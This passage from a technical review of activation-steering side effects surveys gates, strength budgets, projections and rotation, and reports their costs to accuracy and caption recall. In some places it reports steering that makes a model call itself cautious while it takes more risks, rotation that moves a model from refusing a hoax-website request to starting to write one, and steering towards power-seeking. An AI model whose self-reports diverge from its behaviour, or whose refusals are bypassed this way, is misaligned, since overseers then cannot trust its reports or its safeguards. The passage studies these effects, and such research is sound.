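This probably applies to vision-language models too. PAI and SADI edit the last token's attention, so they can degrade the output at only one step in MME's one-word answers, compared with a hundred or more in a long caption.

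Bhandari and Wade switched to written GSM8K solutions. They steered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards positive or negative sentiment, usually at the strength that gave half the largest effect they could achieve. Accuracy fell by 2 to 5 percentage points on average. Their procedure biased this figure downwards, because when a run lost more than 10 points, they reduced the strength to give 40% of the largest effect, and then 30%. A minority of runs on two of the models ended up at these weaker settings.

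Without steering, compressing Mistral-7B, one of the three models, to 4-bit numbers lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%. On average across the three models, 8-bit compression did not noticeably change how much steering reduced performance.

Written tests can be scored wrongly because a program has to find the final number in each solution. When Bhandari and Wade corrected their program, 1,644 scores changed, and a run that had seemed to lose too much accuracy turned out to be normal.

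Bhandari and Wade also steered the length of the models' reasoning, where the main danger was that the models would suddenly break down. Steering towards longer answers worked gradually at first. Qwen2.5-7B's typical answer grew from 203 to 258 tokens, but at higher strengths the answers ran on to the limit. Steering towards shorter answers reduced their length by only 12% to 30%, depending on the model, before the models suddenly produced nothing. The average length of the completed answers doesn't show these failures, so Bhandari and Wade also report the share of answers that failed.

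### Steering compared with prompting

Developers have little reason to accept these side effects if prompting can produce the same behaviour. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models. Each method was used to bring a given concept into answers to ordinary requests, with up to 500 concepts tested. The study combined eleven measures of damage into one score, covering areas such as fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety.

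Yang, Jiang and colleagues found that every activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt also did more damage overall. This result hardly depends on how the measures are weighted. The researchers drew a million random sets of weights, and in more than 99.8% of them no method beat the prompt on both effect and damage. Steering can still be useful, because some methods had a much stronger effect than the prompt.

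They also tested prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives results for the smaller model, on scales from 0 to 2, first for English and then for the average of the other languages:

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 1.08 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.06 |
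| Learned vectors in all layers (A-PSR) | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| Learned vector in one layer (RePS) | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.48 → 0.82 | 0.17 → 0.43 |
| Difference between averages (DiffMean) | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |

DiffMean, the method closest to the vectors in Ong and colleagues' matrix, had the weakest effect in this table and the greatest loss of fluency. In the other languages, its intended effect was the same as in English, but the loss of fluency was more than twice as large. A developer who tests a vector only in English could miss this larger loss.

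The comparison may be somewhat unfair to DiffMean, because all the single-layer methods had to steer at layer 20, and another layer might have suited DiffMean better. The task also causes some loss of relevance, because the training examples had to include the concept even at the expense of coherence. A vector that reproduces them faithfully will therefore sometimes take an answer off topic. The prompt contained a similar instruction, but the answers it produced lost much less relevance.

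Weak steering sometimes improved MMLU accuracy slightly. When Yang, Jiang and colleagues reversed the steering direction, the gains disappeared or became losses, so the improvement depends on the particular concept and a small disturbance alone doesn't explain it.

### Asking a steered model about itself

Questionnaires would be an easy way to look for changes in a model's character. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether the answers can be trusted. They steered four open models along directions related to risk, then gave them questionnaires and, separately, tasks in which they had to take or avoid risks.

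Vectors built from descriptions of personality changed the questionnaire answers more than random vectors did in 31 of 40 combinations of model, method and test, but changed the choices in the tasks in none of 40. Vectors built from the models' own earlier choices clearly affected behaviour in all 16 combinations, but affected the questionnaire answers no more than random vectors did. Kocielnik and colleagues could make a model describe itself as cautious while it took more risks, or the reverse, by adding a vector of each kind with opposite signs. This worked in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model.

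## Ways to limit side effects

ITI adds the same vectors to every answer, including answers that were already right. Developers can avoid such unnecessary changes by restricting when an edit applies, how strong it is, or which directions it may change.

### Gates that switch an edit on and off

Conditional steering multiplies the edit by a gate $g$ between 0 and 1, calculated from the current activation:

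$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\, g(h_t)\, v$$

When $g = 0$, the method does not edit the current token, though edits to earlier tokens can still affect it through stored keys and values. CAST sets the gate to 0 or 1 depending on how closely the activation matches a direction for relevant inputs. DSAS uses a probe's output, so the steering strength varies smoothly.

Both methods apply the whole vector once the gate is open. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add a gate for each dimension of the residual stream:

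$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\, g(h_t)\,\big(m^{\text{sep}} \odot m^{\text{post}}(h_t)\big) \odot v$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication dimension by dimension. The fixed mask $m^{\text{sep}}$ keeps only dimensions whose values reliably differ between, say, toxic and harmless text. The mask $m^{\text{post}}$ is recalculated at every token and keeps a dimension only if its current value is more typical of toxic text. Suppose a dimension averages 1.0 in toxic text and 0 in harmless text, with the same spread in both. Steering then shifts the dimension if its current value is 0.8 but not if it is 0.3.

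Fereidouni and colleagues compared methods at the strength that reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3%. Gemma-3-4B gave toxic continuations 6.52% of the time without steering, 3.52% with DSAS and 0.48% with DSAS and the new masks. On Qwen-3-1.7B, the rates were 6.42%, 4.06% and 2.32%. Adding the masks reduced Gemma's toxicity further while harming its abilities about as much as DSAS alone. The average probability of the correct MMLU answer was 0.586 without steering, 0.573 with DSAS and 0.569 with DSAS and the masks.

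A gate limits side effects only if it stays closed on unrelated inputs. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) used CAST to steer Llama-3.1-8B towards traits such as power-seeking, and the model's accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems fell from 75.2% to 41.8%. The gate must often have been open on these problems, even though they had nothing to do with the trait.

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) adds a gate that leaves the steering strength unchanged for prompts similar to the examples behind the steering vector, reduces it for less similar ones, and switches steering off when a prompt is less similar than every reference example. This avoids applying a vector where nobody has checked its effect, but leaves any errors on unusual prompts uncorrected.

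### A gate for uncertain words in captions

Lei, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *See Only When Needed*, apply the idea to attention heads. Their method, which shares the abbreviation CAI with the captioning shift but is unrelated to it, changes the logits of image tokens only in late layers and only if the model seems uncertain about the next word. They measure uncertainty by applying the logit lens to the previous layer and calculating the entropy of the resulting word probabilities. If the entropy exceeds a threshold $\gamma$, the edit is

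$$e^h_j \leftarrow e^h_j + w_j\,|e^h_j|, \qquad w_j = \text{sigmoid}(\cos(x, v_j))$$

where $x$ is the current token's state at the bottom of the network and $v_j$ is the vector of image patch $j$. This is PAI's edit with a separate strength for each patch. The strengths differ less than the design suggests. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so $w_j$ lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and even the least relevant patch gets more than a third of the largest possible boost.

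The gate may also be less selective than its description suggests. On one set of yes/no questions, the best entropy threshold was 0.1. If entropy is measured in nats, a 97% to 3% split between two candidate words already exceeds that threshold.

With captions of up to 128 tokens, the gated attention edit alone lowered LLaVA-1.5's sentence-level CHAIR from 56.6% to 43.6% and added 3% to the time per token. PAI's attention edit lowered it only to 54.8% in the same test. Adding PAI's subtraction step to the gated edit lowered CHAIR to 39.6%, at 1.47 times the original running time. On InstructBLIP, this combination lowered CHAIR only from 54.2% to 52.8%. These results don't include recall, so they don't show whether the gate preserves detail.

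Any gate based on uncertainty will miss confident errors, and Lei and colleagues also show such a case. The model's entropy was low in several layers when it invented a plane, so the edit never switched on.

### Adapting the strength to each word

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Where It Matters*, vary the strength of a residual-stream edit during a caption. Their method, TLVS, predicts each word with and without the image and measures how much the two sets of word probabilities differ. It expresses this difference as $z_t$, the number of standard deviations above the usual level, and sets the strength to

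$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{\min} + (\lambda_{\max} - \lambda_{\min})\;\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{z_t - b}{s}\right)$$

Here $b$ and $s$ determine where the strength rises and how steeply. Suppose the strength can range from 0.1 to 0.5, with $b = 1$ and $s = 0.5$. At "the", where the image hardly matters and $z_t = -0.5$, the strength is 0.12. At "bottle", with $z_t = 2.5$, it is 0.48. TLVS can also smooth the strength over time, and it caps it according to the model's confidence. SADI also varies its strength, but between image patches.

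An ablation on AMBER shows what the adaptation adds. Both edited versions use the same steering vectors, which the researchers had refined on human-corrected answers:

| Strength | LLaVA-1.5-7B: answers with a hallucination | LLaVA-1.5-7B: coverage | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: answers with a hallucination | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 36.4% | 50.3% | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Fixed | 28.1% | 44.5% | 20.0% | 48.9% |
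| Adapted to each word | 19.7% | 51.8% | 16.7% | 51.2% |

Steering at a fixed strength made both models mention less of what was in the image. Adapting the strength restored almost all of that coverage and reduced hallucination further. This is some of the best evidence that an edit can avoid losing detail, although a fixed strength equal to the adaptive method's average would have been a stricter comparison.

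The results on COCO captions are more mixed. LLaVA's sentence-level CHAIR fell from 46.0% to 31.2% while recall rose from 78.9% to 82.2%. Qwen2.5-VL's CHAIR fell from 24.0% to 12.0%, but so did recall, from 86.7% to 83.9%. If recall and instance-level CHAIR count the same mentions, the edit removed about three real objects for every two invented ones. In the same comparison, SPARC lowered LLaVA's recall from 78.9% to 61.1%, although its developers had found no loss. Recall evidently depends on details of the set-up as much as CHAIR does.

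TLVS doubles the running time, from 31 to 64 milliseconds per token, because it needs a second prediction without the image. It could also miss errors caused purely by learned language patterns, because the edit is weakest when the model would write a word such as "fork" with the same probability with or without the image. On average, though, invented objects received stronger edits than real ones.

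### Choosing a strength under a budget

Developers can also decide in advance how much damage they will accept. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tests this approach with ordinary steering vectors on four text-only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The chosen strength is the one with the largest effect $G$ on the target behaviour that stays within a budget $\varepsilon$:

$$\alpha^* = \arg\max_{\alpha}\; G(\alpha) \quad \text{such that} \quad \min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

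$L_k$ is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$. The benchmarks are MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (everyday situations). Using the lower end counts uncertainty against the edit. For example, a measured loss of half a point with an interval from −1.6 to +0.6 fails a one-point budget but passes a three-point one.

Raj fixed the layer and strength, then tested them on new questions. There were 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction (more or less of the behaviour):

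| Allowed loss | Combinations with any steering | Effect and budget both confirmed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The intended effects were almost the same on new data, where the probability of the target answer rose by an average of 0.124, compared with 0.125 on the selection data. The budgets failed much more often. Some of those failures may be noise, as Raj acknowledges. For example, if an edit makes 2% of 1,500 answers wrong and corrects another 2%, its average loss is zero, but the confidence interval still extends down to about −1 point.

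A budget also limits losses only on the measures it includes. At the three-point setting, accuracy on GSM8K, which was not in the budget, fell by an average of 10 points, and perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.6%. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, and the loss was statistically significant in 14 of the 56 combinations.

Raj chose the vectors by how they changed the model's choice between two given answers, but a vector that reduced hallucination in this test didn't reduce it in free text. When the models wrote freely, a judge rated hallucination at 1.86 out of 4 without steering and at about 2.08 with steering in either direction. Llama 3.1 also produced some answers that never ended, and the ratings exclude the 12 prompt sets in which this happened.

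For image descriptions, the side-effect budget could include recall. Allowing a drop of at most three points would rule out SADI's published setting on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which seems to lower recall by about six points.

### Projections that protect attention

Luo and colleagues look for the part of an edit that does the damage and remove it. They study steering vectors added to a head's query, $q \leftarrow q + \lambda r$, which change the logit of token $j$ by

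$$\delta_j = \frac{\lambda\, r \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Attention weights depend only on differences between logits, so the edit moves attention from one token to another only if $r$ has a component along the difference between their keys.

On ordinary tasks, most heads concentrate their attention on a few tokens. Luo and colleagues call the smallest set of tokens that receives 80% of a head's attention its focus tokens, and the rest its tail. Unmodified steering vectors often moved attention from the focus tokens to the tail. In one example, the output of a model steered towards power-seeking wrongly stated that a maths problem didn't give the price of a pizza.

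Their method, Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections (SKOP), collects key differences between focus and tail tokens and finds the few directions $U$ that account for 90% of their squared size. It then removes those directions from the steering vector:

$$\tilde r = (I - UU^\top)\, r$$

Suppose two focus tokens have keys (2, 1) and (2, −1), and a tail token has key (0, 0). Their logits are 2, 2 and 0, so they get 47%, 47% and 6% of the attention. If we ignore the constant $\sqrt d$, a steering vector of (−1, 1) changes the logits to 1, −1 and 0, and the tail token's share rises to 24%. The focus and tail keys differ mainly in the first dimension. Removing that dimension from the steering vector leaves (0, 1), which changes the original logits to 3, 1 and 0. The tail token then gets 4%, and the edit can still move attention between the two focus tokens.

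SKOP applies this correction only to the 20% of heads where steering would shift the most attention to the tail. Protecting all attention patterns would prevent steering, because a query edit works only by changing relative scores. When Luo and colleagues removed directions that accounted for just 20% of the variation among all keys, most of the steering effect disappeared.

SKOP still causes some damage, especially in long texts. When the model had to find a fact in 16,000 tokens, its accuracy was 97.8% without steering, 72.6% with unmodified query steering and 88.2% with SKOP. The definition of focus tokens could also cause trouble with images. A sink would count as a focus token because it gets a lot of attention, while a small object that the head barely attends to would be in the unprotected tail.

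### Null-space methods

*AlphaSteer* (2025) protects whole activations. It replaces the fixed steering vector with a term that depends on the activation, $\Delta P h$, where $P$ removes every direction found in a set of harmless examples $H_b$. For those examples the edit is exactly zero:

$$\Delta P H_b = 0$$

The guarantee covers the collected activations and their linear combinations. With enough varied examples, these may fill the whole space and leave no direction for steering. A developer would then have to ignore the weaker directions and accept small changes to harmless inputs.

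In vision-language models, researchers have used a similar projection to remove directions linked to hallucination from the weights. With those directions in $V$, the edit to a layer's last MLP matrix is

$$W \leftarrow (I - VV^\top)\, W$$

The result depends on how the developer finds $V$. In *DARE to Mitigate Hallucination*, Lee, Lee and Park (2026) examined directions found by comparing true and hallucinated captions. Removing these directions often barely changed the score gap between the true word and the invented one, so the model still wrote the invented one. Attention to image tokens also fell. Lee and colleagues therefore also use directions from pairs of photographs identical except for one removed object, and from the changes in activations just before the model names an invented object.

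Projections can also keep several edits from interfering. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) proves that, with suitable coordinates, steering one concept leaves the coordinates of the others unchanged and that the order of the edits doesn't matter. Without such coordinates, a second edit can overwrite the first.

### A protected readout and a changed decision

These guarantees hold only at the edited layer. Huang points out that an edit $\delta$ with $A\delta = 0$ preserves the linear readout $Ah$ but may still change what later layers compute from the activation.

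Suppose the first number in a two-dimensional activation $h = (2, 1)$ represents the evidence for a bottle in the picture. A developer protects this readout with $A = (1, 0)$ and adds $\delta = (0, 3)$. The activation becomes $(2, 4)$, and the evidence for the bottle is still 2.

Suppose a later neuron computes $\max(0, h_1 - h_2)$, and the model mentions the bottle in its description only if the result is positive. The edit changes the result from 1 to 0, so the model omits the bottle.

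The edit can change the decision even if later layers use only the protected number. It increases the activation's length from 2.24 to 4.47, and normalisation divides the activation by that length, so the normalised evidence for the bottle falls from 0.89 to 0.45. If the model mentions the bottle only when this value is at least 0.6, it again leaves the bottle out.

### Rotation

Vu and Nguyen's method avoids this change in length by rotating activations to a set angle within a plane. They argue that direction matters more than length because current models normalise activations before each block.

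After normalisation, adding a vector also rotates the activation, but the angle depends on the activation's original length. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 to an activation of length 10 turns it by 45°. In a later layer, where the activation might have length 40, the same vector turns it by only 14°. Setting the angle directly removes this dependence. Removing a direction completely corresponds to setting the activation at 90° to it.

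Rotating an activation can also change a decision, even though it preserves the activation's length. In the bottle example, turning (2, 1) to (1, 2) keeps the length at 2.24, but the evidence for the bottle falls from 2 to 1, and the later neuron again gives 0. Turning every activation to the same angle also erases any information that the original angles carried. Vu and Nguyen limit this loss with an adaptive version that rotates only activations aligned with the target feature.

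Increasing the angle doesn't steadily strengthen or weaken one behaviour. When asked to create a hoax website, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused at 20°, described a fictional example at 100°, began writing the site at 200°, and suggested a site that teaches people to spot misinformation at 300°.

### The designs compared on one text model

Luo and colleagues tested several designs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The second column averages a judge's ratings, from 1 to 4, for power-seeking, wealth-seeking and corrigibility (accepting correction by humans). The last averages accuracy on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and a test of instruction following:

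| Method | Target behaviours | True × informative | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 46.1% | 59.6% |
| Vector in the residual stream | 2.46 | 76.8% | 20.3% |
| ITI, all heads | 2.44 | 66.8% | 26.4% |
| Query vector | 2.61 | 66.1% | 26.6% |
| Gate (CAST) | 2.08 | 58.2% | 38.9% |
| Rotation | 2.12 | 56.9% | 49.7% |
| Query vector with projection (SKOP) | 2.60 | 65.9% | 55.5% |

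The two query methods give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the projection, which kept nearly the whole effect and prevented most of the damage. Rotation and the gate did less damage than the plain vectors, but their effects were also much weaker. Luo and colleagues tuned each method for the strongest effect, so the table doesn't show how much damage the methods would do at equal effect. They also applied ITI to all heads, whereas its developers had found that using a selected few dozen worked better.

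Comparable evidence for vision-language models is missing. Lei et al. and Zhang et al. both tested LLaVA-1.5, but the unedited model's sentence-level CHAIR was 56.6% in one study and 46.0% in the other. Neither study tested a projection like SKOP or a rotation.

### A test that would expose the damage

A good test would fix the edit before the final measurement. Developers often try many layers and strengths and report the best result, which *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) warns may overstate the performance of a single setting chosen in advance. A fairer procedure for an edit to attention heads would be:

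1. Divide the images into three sets, for building the edit, choosing its strength and testing it.
2. On the second set, try several strengths and choose one under a budget that limits losses in recall, caption length and written maths.
3. On the third set, compare the edit with random directions of the same size and with the same number of random heads in each layer.
4. Compare it with a prompt that asks for caution, with re-ranking by an outside detector, and with unedited captions cut to the same length. Adjust the methods to equal recall before comparing their invented objects.
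5. Report results for crowded scenes and small objects separately.

Random controls show whether the choice of direction or heads matters. Raj compared the real steering vectors with random vectors of the same length, vectors built from shuffled labels, and random vectors scaled to disturb unrelated predictions just as much. None of these controls had much effect on the target behaviour, so general disruption can't explain the effect of the real vectors.

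Average scores can hide damage, so the test should also measure the share of right answers that an edit makes wrong, as Huang proposes. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. One edit corrects 40 wrong answers and makes 10 right ones wrong, while another corrects 110 and makes 80 wrong. Both gain 30 right answers, but the first loses 1.25% of the originally right answers and the second loses 10%. The same calculation works for objects in captions if a researcher checks which real objects the edit removes from them.

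*Focus Matters* (2026) checks captions more directly by keeping the original text fixed and measuring how an edit changes the log-probability of invented and real object words separately. Its preferred edit made invented words less likely and lowered the average log-probability of real words by only 0.020, equivalent to a 2% drop in probability. This check avoids the effects of caption length, but it can't detect loops or omissions that arise once the model writes its own text.

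The test also needs enough images. If an edit adds or removes mentions of 10% of the listed objects, the change in recall has a margin of error of about 1.6 points for 500 photographs with three listed objects each. For 50 crowded photographs with eight objects each, the margin is about 3 points, so the test could easily miss a two-point loss.

Published studies cover most of these items, but none covers them all:

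| Item | Studies that include it |
|---|---|
| Several strengths | Li, Patel and colleagues; Xu and colleagues; Luo and colleagues; Raj |
| Random directions | Li, Patel and colleagues; Kocielnik and colleagues; Raj |
| Random heads | Tang and colleagues; Yang, Li and colleagues; Sandhu and colleagues |
| Recall beside CHAIR | Tang and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues |
| Recall and caption length beside CHAIR | Fazli and colleagues; Sandhu and colleagues |
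| Written answers beside multiple choice | Bhandari and Wade; Luo and colleagues; Raj |
| Prompting as a baseline | Li, Patel and colleagues; Yang, Jiang and colleagues |
| Re-ranking | Zohrabi and colleagues |
| Separate scores for crowded scenes | none of these |
| Head edits on a current vision-language model | none of these |

Zhang and colleagues come closest to studying crowded scenes, but they grouped captions by the number of objects mentioned only to examine how strongly the method intervened. Zohrabi and colleagues tested the relatively recent Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, but they used re-ranking and correction, which don't change the attention heads.
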